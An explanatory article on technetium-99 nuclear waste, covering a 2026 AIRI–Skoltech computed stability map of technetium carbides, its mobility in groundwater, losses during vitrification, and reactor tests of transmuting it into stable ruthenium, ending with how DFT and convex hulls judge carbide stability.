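# The search for stable technetium-99 carbides by AIRI and Skoltech

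## What was announced, and why is technetium-99 a problem?

Technetium-99 is a radioactive metal that forms inside nuclear reactors and takes more than two hundred thousand years to lose half of its radioactivity. One proposal is to combine it with carbon into a solid, called a technetium carbide. The solid would hold the metal in storage and could later be put into a reactor, where neutrons would turn the technetium into stable ruthenium. But chemists disagree about which technetium carbides exist.

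On 28 January 2026 a group of Russian institutions announced a computed map of these compounds. Skoltech's *Scientists examined the stability of crystalline structures intended for nuclear waste handling* (2026) lists five participants, which are Skoltech itself, a science and technology university in Moscow; AIRI, a Moscow AI research institute; Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which has its own AI laboratory; the Mendeleev University, a Moscow school of chemical engineering; and the Frumkin Institute, the Russian Academy of Sciences' institute for physical chemistry and electrochemistry. The paper behind the announcement is *First-Principles Data-Driven Approach for Assessment of Stability of Tc-C systems* (the Tc–C study).

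The researchers modelled technetium crystals on a computer with carbon atoms placed in the gaps between the metal atoms, and estimated the energy of more than 330,000 different arrangements. They ran full quantum-mechanical calculations on fewer than 0.2% of these and trained a neural network on the results to predict the rest. They used the energies to draw a phase diagram, a chart of which form of the material is stable at each temperature and carbon content. Radion Zaripov, a doctoral student at Skoltech, called it a "stability map of technetium carbides for experimenters and technologists". He expects it to help them choose conditions that keep technetium firmly in the solid, and then conditions for converting it to ruthenium.

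All of this work is computational. The team made no carbide, extracted no technetium from waste and transmuted none. Calculation is attractive because technetium's radioactivity makes laboratory work difficult, so there are few measurements of its solid compounds. Existing calculations were also limited. Skoltech mentions a large open database that held only a few hundred technetium–carbon structures, all unstable.

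The crystals in the Tc–C study are technetium metal with some carbon in it, since carbon makes up at most 20% of their atoms. Skoltech's announcement can mislead on this point because it describes storing technetium in "a carbon matrix", which suggests specks of metal inside a block of carbon.

Eight researchers had presented a short version of the work at the International Symposium on Technetium and Rhenium (2025) in Moscow in early November 2025, nearly three months before the announcement. It included a diagram covering 0 to 2,000 kelvin (about 1,730 °C). One of the eight, Konstantin German, a technetium chemist at the Frumkin Institute, had published on technetium carbides two decades earlier. In *Tc Carbide and New Orthorhombic Tc Metal Phase*, German, Peretrukhin and colleagues (2005) re-examined the technetium-rich carbides for use in reactor targets and reported making the carbide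 under milder conditions than chemists had used before.

### A fission product with a long life

Every technetium atom has 43 protons in its nucleus. Isotopes of an element differ in their number of neutrons, and technetium-99 (Tc-99) has 56, for a total of 99 protons and neutrons. No isotope of technetium is stable, so almost none of the element survives in nature, and chemists have known it only since 1937. Hospitals use Tc-99m for scans, which is an excited state of the same nucleus with a half-life of about six hours.

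Reactors make Tc-99 by fission. A uranium or plutonium nucleus absorbs a neutron and splits, usually into two lighter nuclei. These fragments and the nuclei they decay into are called fission products. About 6% of fissions eventually produce an atom of Tc-99. Skoltech's announcement loosely describes this as nearly 6% of all fission products. Because each fission usually leaves two fragments, Tc-99 makes up about 3% of fission products by number and slightly less by weight, which is still a large share for a single isotope.

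*Иммобилизация технеция в натрийалюможелезофосфатное стекло* (Danilov, Frolova and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a phosphate glass for technetium, cites 21 kilograms of technetium a year for a 1,000-megawatt light-water reactor. Figures for spent fuel agree with that. *Технеций в газовых выбросах технологии остекловывания радиоактивных отходов* (Ustinov and Yakunin, 2021), a review of how technetium escapes during glass-making, collects values for the VVER, the Russian pressurised-water reactor. They range from 16 grams per tonne in barely used fuel to 1,350 grams per tonne in fuel with a long service life. Ordinary spent fuel contains around a kilogram per tonne, so about 21 tonnes of it would contain 21 kilograms.

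The review also repeats a rule of thumb that a reactor produces 28 milligrams of technetium for each kilowatt of power sustained for a day, but the unit must be the megawatt. A megawatt-day of heat uses up only about a gram of uranium, and the printed figure would mean that this one gram yields 28 grams of technetium.

The half-life of an isotope is the time in which half of its atoms decay. For Tc-99 it is about 211,000 years (older papers give 212,000 or 213,000). After 10,000 years, 97% of the Tc-99 in a waste store would still be there. It would take ten half-lives, more than two million years, for the amount to fall to about a thousandth.

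A long half-life also means that few atoms decay in any one second. Caesium-137, another fission product, has a half-life of 30 years, and a gram of it undergoes about 5,000 times as many decays per second as a gram of Tc-99. Each Tc-99 decay emits a beta particle (a fast electron) with too little energy to pass through the wall of a glass vessel, so it is easy to shield people from a container of technetium. The danger is that someone will swallow or inhale it, perhaps a very long time from now and far from where it was buried, and that depends on whether the technetium can travel.

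### Pertechnetate in groundwater

Technetium-99 spreads easily because one of its forms, pertechnetate, dissolves readily in water. Technetium can take nine oxidation states, from −1 to +7. An atom's oxidation state is roughly the number of electrons it has given up to its neighbours. Where oxygen is plentiful, technetium reaches +7, and each atom binds four oxygen atoms to form pertechnetate (TcO₄⁻), a negatively charged ion. Pertechnetate is the main form of technetium in oxidising water at almost any pH.

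Engineers often surround buried waste with bentonite, a clay that swells, lets little water through and binds many radioactive elements. Clay surfaces are mostly negative, so they attract positive ions such as caesium and strontium but let negatively charged pertechnetate pass. Artemyev and colleagues studied bentonite that Russia might use in the planned Yeniseisky deep repository near Krasnoyarsk. In an abstract for the International Symposium on Technetium and Rhenium, they note that a clay with little reduced iron, sulfide or dissolved organic matter does not immobilise technetium at all.

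Those ingredients give electrons back to technetium, taking it from +7 down to +4, a state in which it forms solids that barely dissolve. When Artemyev's group mixed 5% iron powder by weight into the clay, the mixture took up 99% of the technetium within eight hours. Only part of that was tightly bound, at least 36% by their figure. Another group at the symposium, Abramova and colleagues, left a carbon-steel plate in a model solution for seven days and found that 98.7% of the technetium had left the solution, mostly onto ferrihydrite, a kind of rust. A steel container could therefore help hold technetium even as it corrodes.

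The same chemistry also occurs in nature. Volostnikov and colleagues collected water and silt from two lakes and a river near the Kalinin nuclear power plant, north-west of Moscow. Technetium left the water faster in lakes with more algae and nutrients, because decaying organic matter used up the oxygen near the bottom and let bacteria build a layer of reduced iron and sulfur in the silt. Nitrates and sulfates slowed the uptake.

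Touiza, Ananiev and Lavrukhin (2025) titled their review *The redox behavior of technetium is central to its mobility*. This behavior is a problem for a repository because oxygen can turn reduced technetium back into pertechnetate, which can move again. Experiments lasting hours or days show that iron captures technetium quickly, but they don't show whether a barrier can stay low in oxygen for a time comparable with the half-life.

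### Why glass is awkward

The usual treatment for highly radioactive liquid waste is vitrification. Operators dry the liquid, heat the residue with glass-forming ingredients to around 1,000 °C or more, and let the melt set into a block that corrodes only slowly in water. Danilov and colleagues describe vitrification as the only method used industrially for such waste.

Technetium is poorly suited to this process because its highest oxide, Tc₂O₇, melts at 119.5 °C and boils at 311 °C, so technetium in that form can evaporate long before the glass forms. Losses depend on the plant and the recipe, and published figures vary widely. In one test that Ustinov and Yakunin cite, drying at 500 °C released 0.005% of the technetium, and six hours in the melt at 1,050 °C released another 2.9%. The highest loss in their range is 70%. Danilov and colleagues cite a study of borosilicate glass in which more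 than 90% escaped between 1,150 and 1,250 °C.

Technetium losses vary partly because a crust of cooler, unmelted feed can cover the glass in a working melter and trap vapour beneath it. The Savannah River site in the United States lost less than 10% of its technetium over two and a half years of production, while a small test melter there without such a crust lost about 30%. Caesium increases the losses because it forms a pertechnetate that vaporises, and reactor waste contains plenty of caesium.

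Plants can capture technetium that escapes from the melt and return it to the melter. At Hanford, a former plutonium site in Washington State, one stage of the gas-cleaning system caught up to 52% of the technetium that reached it, and another caught up to 99.8%. Capture and recycling require extra equipment and add a stream of radioactive liquid, but they mean that a 70% loss from the glass is an engineering nuisance and does not by itself imply a release of that size.

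A cooler melt also helps. Danilov and colleagues made their phosphate glass at 950 °C in a closed apparatus so that they could account for what escaped. Up to 30% of the technetium ended up in the traps and tubing, and at least 60% in the glass. In water at 90 °C, the glass released technetium about as slowly as borosilicate glass does, so glass can hold technetium if enough of it stays in the melt. In *Innovative Technetium oxides*, a doctoral thesis from Sheffield, Wilkinson (2024) raises the concern that conditions in current British practice favour Tc₂O₇, which turns straight into pertechnetate if it meets water after disposal. Wilkinson also describes the methods for long-term immobilisation as uncertain worldwide.

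In technetium metal, and in carbides that resemble it, technetium is not bonded to oxygen and its oxidation state is near zero, so it would have to corrode before it could become pertechnetate. Some of the technetium in spent fuel sits in tiny metallic grains with molybdenum, ruthenium, rhodium and palladium, which hint at how slow this corrosion can be. Volgin and colleagues, also at the International Symposium on Technetium and Rhenium, made alloys to imitate these grains and found that the alloys withstood air at 400 to 450 °C and strong nitric acid. At about 1,000 °C in air, volatile technetium oxides could escape again. The test provides little direct evidence about carbides, because ruthenium made up most of the alloy and technetium at most 5% of its atoms.

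### Carbon in the gaps of a metal

A carbide is a compound of a metal with carbon. In the carbides discussed here, the metal atoms stay roughly where they are in the pure metal, and the much smaller carbon atoms sit in the gaps between them. Chemists call this interstitial carbon. *Physicists undiscover technetium carbide* (2016), a news article about an earlier calculation, uses "low-carbon" for carbides with fewer carbon atoms than metal atoms. Examples are Tc₈C and Tc₆C, which have eight and six technetium atoms for each carbon atom.

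The gaps are easiest to see in a model made of equal balls. Each ball in the first layer touches six others in that layer, and the second layer sits in the hollows of the first. The third layer has two possible positions. If its balls lie directly above those of the first layer, and the pattern repeats every two layers, the stacking is hexagonal (hcp). If they lie above the first-layer hollows that the second layer left empty, and the pattern repeats every three layers, the stacking is cubic (fcc). Both pack the balls equally tightly.

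Technetium metal is hexagonal at room temperature. In another abstract for the symposium, Volkov reports a way to make cubic technetium metal with hydrogen, and a structural change between 300 and 350 °C. The Tc–C study examined carbon in both structures.

Each stacking has tetrahedral gaps, which lie between four metal atoms, and octahedral gaps, which lie between six, three in one layer and three in the next. If the atoms were rigid balls, an octahedral gap would fit a sphere with 41% of their radius, and a tetrahedral gap one with only 22%. Carbon therefore tends to occupy the octahedral gaps, though even there it pushes the metal atoms apart a little. Both the hexagonal and the cubic stacking have one octahedral gap per metal atom, so the share of these gaps that hold carbon determines the composition. When all of them are full, there is one carbon atom for each technetium atom, and the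 compound is the monocarbide, TcC.

Researchers report carbon content either in atomic per cent (at.%), which is carbon's share of the atoms, or in per cent by weight, which is its share of the mass. The figure by weight is much smaller because a carbon atom weighs about 12 atomic mass units and a Tc-99 atom about 99. For example, 100 grams of a sample with 1.96% carbon by weight contains 1.96 grams of carbon, or 0.163 moles (1.96 ÷ 12), and 98.04 grams of technetium, or 0.990 moles (98.04 ÷ 99). Its carbon content is therefore 0.163 ÷ (0.163 + 0.990), or about 14 at.%, close to the proportion in Tc₆C.

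| Formula | Octahedral gaps that hold carbon | Carbon, at.% | Carbon, % by weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tc₈C | 1 in 8 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| Tc₆C | 1 in 6 | 14.3 | 2.0 |
| Tc₄C | 1 in 4 | 20.0 | 2.9 |
| TcC | all | 50.0 | 10.8 |

The formula does not specify which gaps the carbon atoms occupy, and each possible arrangement is called a configuration. A block of crystal with 16 octahedral gaps and 4 carbon atoms has 1,820 configurations, though many are the same pattern turned or shifted, and larger blocks have far more. Their energies often differ only slightly. These differences are measured in millielectronvolts (meV) per atom, where 1 meV is a thousandth of the energy an electron gains when it crosses one volt. The typical energy of heat motion at room temperature is about 26 meV, and Skoltech puts the neural network's error at a few meV per atom.

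## How is technetium-99 turned into ruthenium-100?

A technetium-99 nucleus that absorbs one neutron usually becomes stable ruthenium within a minute. Changing one kind of nucleus into another is called transmutation. It is usually done in reactors because they produce enormous numbers of free neutrons. A piece of material put into a reactor to be transmuted is called a target.

The neutron raises the mass number from 99 to 100. It also leaves the new nucleus, Tc-100, with about 6.8 million electronvolts of surplus energy, according to the evaluated data of Singh and Chen (2021), in *99Tc(n,γ),(n,n):resonances*. The nucleus sheds this energy almost at once as gamma rays. Tc-100 is still unstable, and one of its neutrons soon turns into a proton and emits a beta particle. With 44 protons, the atom is now ruthenium:

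Tc-99 + neutron → Tc-100 → Ru-100 + beta particle

Tc-100 has a half-life of 15.8 seconds, according to *Experimental verification of neutron phenomenology in lead and transmutation* (Arnould, Bompas and colleagues, 1999), which describes an experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The decay therefore adds almost nothing to the duration of the process, and nearly all the time passes before the technetium-99 nucleus captures a neutron.

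Technetium-99 also decays naturally into ruthenium, with a half-life of 211,000 years. This produces ruthenium-99, not ruthenium-100, because the nucleus gains no neutron.

Ruthenium that stays in the reactor can also absorb neutrons, which turns Ru-100 into Ru-101 and then Ru-102. Both products are stable, and Ru-100 captures neutrons only weakly, so Arnould and colleagues conclude that the process creates essentially no new radioactive elements. Measurements in *Technetium transmutation and production of artificial stable ruthenium* (Peretroukhine, Radchenko and colleagues, 2004) support this. Ruthenium from a target in which 51% of the technetium had reacted was 99.34% Ru-100 and 0.54% Ru-101, with less than 0.01% of the heavier stable isotopes.

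### How long it takes

The number of technetium atoms in a target falls exponentially:

N(t) = N₀ exp(−σφt)

Here N₀ is the initial number of Tc-99 atoms and N(t) is the number left after t seconds of irradiation. The flux, φ, is the number of neutrons that cross each square centimetre per second. The capture cross-section, σ, expresses the chance of capture as an area, as if each nucleus were a small disc that a neutron could hit. Physicists measure it in barns, and one barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. The product σφ is the chance per second that a given nucleus captures a neutron.

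With a cross-section of 20 barns (2 × 10⁻²³ cm²) and a flux of 10¹⁴ neutrons per cm² per second, σφ is 2 × 10⁻⁹ per second, so one technetium nucleus in 500 million reacts each second. Half of the technetium is gone when σφt equals the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693), which takes 0.693 ÷ (2 × 10⁻⁹), or about 350 million seconds (11 years). Each further 11 years halves what is left, so converting 90% takes 36 years and converting 99% takes 73.

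The value of 20 barns is sound for thermal neutrons, which have slowed until their energy matches the heat motion around them, about 0.025 electronvolts at room temperature. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Data for Tc Isotopes (Z=43)* lists 20 ± 1 barns, and a Japan Atomic Energy Agency data library lists 19.64. Some measurements are closer to 23 barns, which would shorten the 11 years to nine and a half.

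The example is less realistic in assuming that the reactor never stops, that the flux is the same throughout the target and that all the neutrons are thermal. Peretroukhine and colleagues cite calculations by other groups that most modern reactors and accelerators need 10 to 50 years to convert half of a target.

### The resonance near 5.6 eV

Fission releases neutrons with around two million electronvolts of energy, which they lose as they bounce off other nuclei. As they slow, they pass through energies called resonances, where technetium captures them far more readily because the energy the neutron brings in matches an energy level of Tc-100. The lowest resonance in Singh and Chen's tables is at 5.58 eV, and the next strong one is near 20 eV. Arnould and colleagues put the cross-section at the 5.6 eV resonance at 4,000 barns, 200 times the thermal value.

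Resonance capture adds a second term to the rate, so each nucleus reacts with a chance per second of σφ + Iφ′. Here φ′ is the flux of neutrons still slowing down, per unit of the logarithm of energy, and I is the resonance integral, which adds up the cross-section over all energies above thermal. Arnould and colleagues use 310 barns for I, close to the value in the Japanese library, although measurements have ranged from under 200 to about 400. If φ′ is one-twentieth of the thermal flux, the second term adds 15.5 barns to the effective cross-section, and the half-conversion time in the example drops from 11 years to about six.

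That gain is available only in a thin or dilute target. Technetium metal has a density of 11.5 grams, or 7 × 10²² atoms, per cubic centimetre. With a cross-section of 4,000 barns, a neutron travels on average only 0.036 mm into the metal before a nucleus captures it. With 20 barns it travels about 7 mm. The outer skin of a solid rod therefore absorbs most of the neutrons at the resonance energy before they reach the inside, an effect called resonance self-shielding. A thicker rod holds more technetium but captures fewer of these neutrons per atom.

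Above the resonances, capture becomes much rarer. *Average neutron cross sections of 99Tc*, which reports measurements made at a European Commission laboratory in Geel, Belgium, gives a capture cross section of only 1.08 barns at 30,000 eV. This is a disadvantage for fast reactors, where most neutrons stay at high energies. A high neutron flux can partly compensate, or operators can surround the target with a moderator, a material of light atoms that slows neutrons down.

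### What happened in the reactors

The best-documented European tests took place in the High Flux Reactor at Petten in the Netherlands, under a collaboration called EFTTRA. *Transmutation of Technetium and Iodine* (1996), the European Commission's record of the first test, reports 192.95 full-power days of irradiation over eight reactor cycles. The test also included samples of iodine compounds, because an isotope of iodine is another long-lived fission product.

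The technetium was in six rods of pure metal. Konings, Walker and colleagues (1998), in *Transmutation of technetium*, scanned slices of the irradiated rods with an electron beam to locate the ruthenium. Ruthenium made up about 6% of the metal at the centre and 12 to 18% near the rim, as self-shielding should produce. The average was only 6 to 7%, so the enriched rim must have been thin.

*Transmutation of Technetium in the Petten High Flux Reactor* (Konings, Kloosterman and colleagues, 1998), a companion paper, compared measurements of one rod with computer simulations. The measured average conversion was 6.4% near the bottom of the rod and 6.1% near the top. One program, KENO, predicted reasonably close averages of 6.1% and 5.7%, but the wrong profile from centre to rim. The profile from a second program, MCNP, which follows the cross-section point by point in energy, agreed much better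 with the measurements. A calculation can therefore get the total about right but be wrong about where in the target the conversion happens.

Peretroukhine and colleagues cite a longer irradiation at Petten, which converted 16 to 18% of the technetium in 579 days at a thermal flux of 2 × 10¹⁴. The simple formula with 20 barns gives 18%. The agreement is partly luck, because the formula leaves out the extra capture at resonances and the shielding inside the rods, which have opposite effects. They also cite a test in a fast reactor at Hanford, which converted 0.67% in ten days with a metal hydride around the target as a moderator.

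The fastest conversion took place in SM-3, a reactor at the Research Institute of Atomic Reactors in Dimitrovgrad. The technetium came from reprocessing waste at the Mayak plant in the Urals. Chemists in Moscow reduced it to metal, rolled it into foil and cut out more than a hundred discs, each 6 mm across and 0.3 mm thick. The thermal flux was 1.2 × 10¹⁵, twelve times that of the worked example. The team removed discs when it calculated that 30, 50 and 70% of the technetium should have reacted, and found 34, 51 and 71% ruthenium. At this rate, half of the technetium reacts in about 150 days.

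Thermal neutrons alone would have needed about 330 days at that flux, so faster neutrons must have caused roughly half of the conversion. The thin discs made this possible, although even 0.3 mm is about eight times the average distance a neutron at the resonance peak travels.

| Irradiation | Duration | Technetium converted | Time to convert half at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford, fast reactor with moderator | 10 days | 0.67% | 2.8 years |
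| Petten, first test | 193 days | about 6% | about 6 years |
| Petten, longer test | 579 days | 16–18% | about 6 years |
| SM-3, thin discs | about 150 days | 50% | about 5 months |

SM-3 is a poor guide to what an ordinary reactor could do, because the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International describes it as the world's highest-flux research reactor. Each disc also weighed only about a tenth of a gram, so a hundred of them held roughly 10 grams, while a large power reactor makes about 21 kilograms of technetium a year. For thicker targets, of metal up to 5 mm, Kozar and Peretrukhin (1997) calculated in *Transmutation of Tc-99 as a New Source of Stable Ruthenium* that the ruthenium yield would peak after 5 to 10 × 10²² thermal neutrons had crossed each square centimetre. That would take 16 to 32 years at the flux of the worked example, and between one and three years at the flux in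 SM-3.

Konings and colleagues saw no change in the microstructure of the Petten rods, which contained little ruthenium. But in Dimitrovgrad, Pichuzhkina, Risovanyy and colleagues found that samples became more brittle as their ruthenium content rose (*Investigation of Structure and Composition of Tc-Ru Reactor Alloys*). The ruthenium was again most concentrated at the surface, so a target may be most likely to crack where it touches its container.

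### Accelerators as a source of neutrons

An accelerator can supply neutrons without a chain reaction. It fires protons at a heavy metal such as lead, and the collisions knock neutrons out of the nuclei, a process called spallation. The CERN experiment that Arnould and colleagues describe used this method with a 334-tonne block of lead and was designed around the 5.6 eV resonance.

A neutron that hits a hydrogen nucleus in water loses half its energy on average, so it can easily skip the resonance. Lead nuclei are about 200 times heavier than a neutron, so a neutron loses only about 1% of its energy each time it hits one. It takes about four collisions to cross the resonance, which gives technetium in the lead several chances to capture it. Lead itself absorbs few neutrons at these energies. The team placed technetium samples in holes in the block and measured capture rates that confirmed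 the idea works. The team did not try to convert a substantial part of any sample.

Other designs, called accelerator-driven systems, surround the lead with nuclear fuel, which multiplies the neutrons but cannot sustain a chain reaction on its own. *The Long History of Promises by Accelerator-driven Systems* (Frieß, Steigerwald and Vogt, 2026) reports that nobody has yet operated a prototype. The most advanced project, MYRRHA in Belgium, began building its first phase in 2024.

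Work on technetium in such machines remains largely theoretical. *Prediction of Spallation Induced Transmutation Rates For Long Lived Fission Products* (2025) models long-lived fission products in a proton accelerator and assumes metallic technetium targets. According to the study, all the technetium left in spent fuel is Tc-99, so chemical separation is enough to make a pure target. Other such elements come as mixtures of isotopes, and the unwanted ones lower the conversion rate.

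Much of the research on transmuting nuclear waste concerns other elements. The waste section of *Nuclear fission* (2026), a review of fission physics, deals with neptunium and americium. These are minor actinides, heavy elements that form when uranium and plutonium absorb neutrons without splitting. Transmuting minor actinides means splitting them, which fast neutrons do well, so a machine that is good at destroying them may not be good at destroying technetium.

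### Ruthenium as a product

Ruthenium is a precious metal related to platinum. According to Peretroukhine and colleagues, it is mainly used to make platinum harder and more resistant to wear in electrical equipment and, as an oxide, to coat the titanium electrodes that produce chlorine from salt water. Ru-100 behaves chemically like natural ruthenium, a mixture of seven isotopes, so it could serve in any of these uses. They don't require a single isotope, but the ruthenium must not be radioactive.

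Leftover technetium is the most obvious contaminant. The Russian group calculated that chemists must reduce the technetium content by a factor of about 200 million before the ruthenium can be used outside the nuclear industry, and by a factor of about 40 million for use within it. At the stricter limit, each gram of ruthenium from a half-converted target would still produce about three technetium decays per second.

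The group came close to showing that this is feasible. Its chemists dissolved irradiated discs in potassium hydroxide with an oxidising salt, then added alcohol so that the ruthenium settled out while the technetium stayed dissolved. This reduced the technetium about 10,000-fold. They then redissolved the ruthenium and distilled it as a volatile oxide, which reduced the technetium by a further factor of about 50,000. Together, the two steps would reduce the technetium about 500 million-fold, more than the stricter limit requires, if the second step works as well on the last traces of technetium as it did in the test. The group recovered about 99% of the ruthenium and detected no radioactivity in the final powder.

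If the target contains traces of uranium, plutonium or other actinides, some of their nuclei split in the reactor and produce Ru-106, a radioactive isotope that cannot be chemically separated from the other ruthenium. Its half-life is about one year, and the only remedies are to wait for it to decay or to start with technetium with almost no actinides in it. The group's limit is between 0.01 and 5 billionths of a gram of actinides per gram of technetium. This is a strict limit for a metal that comes from spent nuclear fuel, but the group expects radiochemical plants to meet it easily.

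Selling the ruthenium would not cover the cost of the process. Peretroukhine and colleagues cite a price of $30 a gram from a mid-1990s handbook, and they concede that artificial ruthenium costs more than the natural metal. At that price, the 21 kilograms of technetium that a large reactor makes each year would yield ruthenium worth about $630,000. They estimate that the world's nuclear power plants make about 8 tonnes of technetium a year, roughly the amount of ruthenium mined annually at the time. Converting all of it could double the ruthenium supply and would bring in about $240 million a year if the price held. In 2004 they expected production to reach industrial scale "in the near future", but it has not.

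### Transmute or bury?

Advocates of transmutation want to remove the hazard instead of containing it. Vladimir Peretroukhine (spelled Peretrukhin there) made this case again in a 2007 Russian–French review with Moisy and colleagues, *Физико-химическое поведение урана и технеция на некоторых новых этапах ядерного топливного цикла*. They argue that groundwater could leach technetium out of glass at any time over hundreds of thousands of years, and that only transmutation solves this permanently. Arnould and colleagues add that technetium-99 and iodine-129 make up 95% of the radiotoxicity of the long-lived fission products. Destroying these two isotopes would therefore remove most of that radiotoxicity.

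Even critics of transmutation accept some of this. Frieß and colleagues point out that the risk from a repository depends on what can travel to the surface, and that fission products such as technetium are far more mobile than the actinides most projects focus on. Splitting actinides also produces more long-lived fission products. If long-term risk justifies transmuting anything, technetium deserves more attention than it gets in current research.

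The case for burying technetium-99 is that transmuting it would bring little benefit. Frieß and colleagues quote a 1996 verdict by a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences that "none of the dose reductions seem large enough to warrant the expense" and the added operational risk. A country that chose transmutation would still need a repository for other long-lived waste, so it would have to pay for both. The workers who dissolve fuel and handle targets would also face a risk today to spare people in the distant future a small one.

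The flux in the worked example converts about 6.3% of the technetium each year if operators keep replacing what has reacted. At that rate, a large power reactor would have to keep about 330 kilograms under irradiation to destroy the 21 kilograms it produces annually, and more if self-shielding slowed the process. Each converted atom also absorbs a neutron that could have helped sustain the chain reaction. For this reason, Peretroukhine and colleagues expect the cost of artificial ruthenium to depend more on the cost of neutrons than on the chemistry. They estimate that the process needs a thermal flux of at least 10¹⁵ to be practical, and only a few research reactors reach that.

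Separation also limits how much technetium can be converted. When a plant dissolves spent fuel in nitric acid, about 10% of the technetium stays behind in metallic grains, according to Peretrukhin, Moisy and colleagues. Unless the plant treats those grains separately, that technetium never gets into a target. Repeated recycling adds to the losses. Frieß and colleagues calculate that a process that recovers 99.9% of a material each time sends about 1% of it to waste over ten cycles.

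These limits make the most ambitious recent proposal hard to accept as it stands. In *New Technology for Old Sites* (2025), SPRIND, the German government's innovation agency, presents a study it carried out with Transmutex, a Swiss company that wants to build an accelerator-driven plant on the site of a former power station. According to the summary, the plant would transmute more than 99% of the technetium-99 in the waste of one nuclear power station over 50 years. It would cost about €1.5 billion to build and €115 million a year to run, and would make a profit from fees and the sale of heat, medical isotopes and raw materials, including ruthenium. The 99% is a design target for a kind of machine that does not yet exist, and the plan depends on reprocessing, which German law currently forbids. Frieß and colleagues also found that parts of the Transmutex study are based on a transmutation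 efficiency of about 40%, while other parts imply complete conversion.

For most countries burial is the better choice at present, since they need a repository anyway and have no plant that could separate technetium or irradiate it by the tonne. The case for transmutation is stronger where reprocessing already yields a fairly pure technetium solution, as it does at Mayak, because much of the cost of separation has already been paid. Russian chemists are still working on transmutation. At the International Symposium on Technetium and Rhenium in November 2025, Konstantin German lectured on the forms and processing of technetium targets, and another contribution covered materials for both immobilising and transmuting the metal. *Precipitation of Poorly Soluble Technetium Compounds from Model Radioactive Waste* describes one candidate, the carbide Tc₆C mixed with free carbon, whose light atoms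 would slow neutrons inside the target. A solid that suited both purposes would let a country store its technetium now and decide about transmutation later.

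## What makes a compound of technetium and carbon stable?

A technetium carbide can serve as a storage solid only if its atoms stay together. It is stable if no other arrangement of the same atoms, including separation into two different solids, has lower energy. Tc₆C, for example, might separate into graphite, the ordinary form of carbon, and either technetium metal or a carbide with less carbon.

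This kind of stability does not cover corrosion. Yang (2026), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Materials Theory and Computation*, points out that materials prone to degrade in air must also be compared with the products of that degradation. A calculation with only technetium and carbon leaves out oxygen and water, so it cannot show how long a carbide would last in a repository.

### How DFT computes an energy

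Researchers usually compute the energy of a crystal with density functional theory (DFT). In principle, the Schrödinger equation gives the energy exactly, but its solution depends on the positions of all the electrons at once. The nine atoms of Tc₈C have 350 electrons with 1,050 coordinates, far too many for any computer to handle directly.

DFT works with the electron density instead, which is the number of electrons per unit of volume at each point and depends on only three coordinates. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964 that the density of a system in its lowest-energy state determines its energy. A program replaces the real electrons with imaginary ones that do not interact but have the same total density. Starting from an estimated density, it calculates the resulting electrical forces and how the imaginary electrons behave under them, which gives a new density. It repeats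 this until the density stops changing. The program then moves the nuclei in the direction of the forces on them until those forces vanish, a step called relaxation.

The approximation lies in one term, the exchange–correlation energy, which corrects for the way real electrons avoid each other and whose exact form is unknown. According to *Exciton dynamics in equilibrium and nonequilibrium regimes* (2025), the most widely used approximations are the local-density approximation, which uses only the density at each point, and generalised gradient approximations, which also use how fast the density changes from point to point. Most calculations on technetium compounds use a generalised gradient approximation called PBE.

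The PBE approximation causes larger errors than the numerical calculation does. Levy, Xue and colleagues (2018), in *Uncovering technetium binary ordered structures from first principles*, used PBE for alloys of technetium with 28 other metals and kept the numerical error to about 1 meV per atom. But DFT and experiment typically disagree by 100 to 200 meV per atom on the energy of forming a compound from its elements, according to Bartel, Trewartha and colleagues (2020) in *A critical examination of compound stability predictions from machine-learned formation energies*. The error falls to about 40 meV per atom in many comparisons between chemically similar solids, because much of it is the same for both solids and cancels.

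### Formation energy

The total energy of a crystal means little on its own, so researchers compare it with the energy of the separate elements. The difference is the formation energy. For a carbide with x technetium atoms per carbon atom, it is

E_f = [E(TcₓC) − x E(Tc) − E(C)] ÷ x

Here E(TcₓC) is the energy of one formula unit, which contains x technetium atoms and one carbon atom. E(Tc) is the energy per atom of hexagonal technetium metal, and E(C) is the energy per atom of graphite. Dividing by x gives the formation energy per technetium atom. Many papers divide by the total number of atoms instead, which gives slightly smaller values for these carbides.

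A compound with a negative formation energy has a lower energy than its separate elements. In *Explaining stability of transition metal carbides* (2016), Wang, German and colleagues calculated formation energies of −0.005 eV per technetium atom for Tc₁₀C, −0.015 eV for Tc₈C and −0.017 eV for Tc₆C, but +0.27 eV for the monocarbide, TcC. The three negative values are very small. By comparison, Levy and colleagues calculated −0.501 eV per atom for TaTc, a compound of technetium and tantalum, which is more than 30 times the value for Tc₆C when both are expressed per atom.

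### The convex hull

A compound with a negative formation energy will not separate into its pure elements, but it could still separate into other compounds. Bartel and colleagues found essentially no correlation between a compound's formation energy and its energy relative to the competing compounds across 85,014 inorganic solids in a large database.

To find the stable compounds, researchers plot formation energy against composition. A mixture of two solids lies on the straight line between their points. The lowest of these lines join to form a boundary called the convex hull. A compound on the hull is stable at absolute zero, while one above it can lower its energy by separating into the two solids at the ends of the line below it.

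Tc₁₀C fails this test. The ten technetium atoms in a formula unit have a combined formation energy of 10 × (−5), or −50 meV. The same atoms could form one unit of Tc₈C, with 8 × (−15), or −120 meV, and leave two atoms of metal, which count as zero. That mixture is lower by 70 meV, or 7 meV per technetium atom. The other two compounds pass:

| Possible separation | Compound, meV | Products, meV | Difference per technetium atom |
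|---|---|---|---|
| Tc₁₀C → Tc₈C + 2 Tc | −50 | −120 | Products lower by 7 meV |
| Tc₈C → Tc₆C + 2 Tc | −120 | −102 | Compound lower by 2.25 meV |
| 4 Tc₆C → 3 Tc₈C + C | −408 | −360 | Compound lower by 2 meV |

The hull also gives the most stable mixture for compositions between those of the stable phases. A sample with one carbon atom for every seven technetium atoms would consist of Tc₈C and Tc₆C in equal numbers of formula units. A sample with equal numbers of carbon and technetium atoms would consist of Tc₆C and graphite, with five of every six carbon atoms in the graphite.

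These energies put both Tc₈C and Tc₆C on the hull, but Wang and colleagues write that only Tc₈C is stable at absolute zero. Rounding cannot explain the conflict, because it can shift each energy by at most half a millielectronvolt, which would leave Tc₆C at least half of its 2 meV advantage. A mistake about the units does not explain it either, because if the values were energies per formula unit, Tc₆C would be stable and Tc₈C would not. The paper's supplement has a plot of the hull and the crystal structures, but no written explanation.

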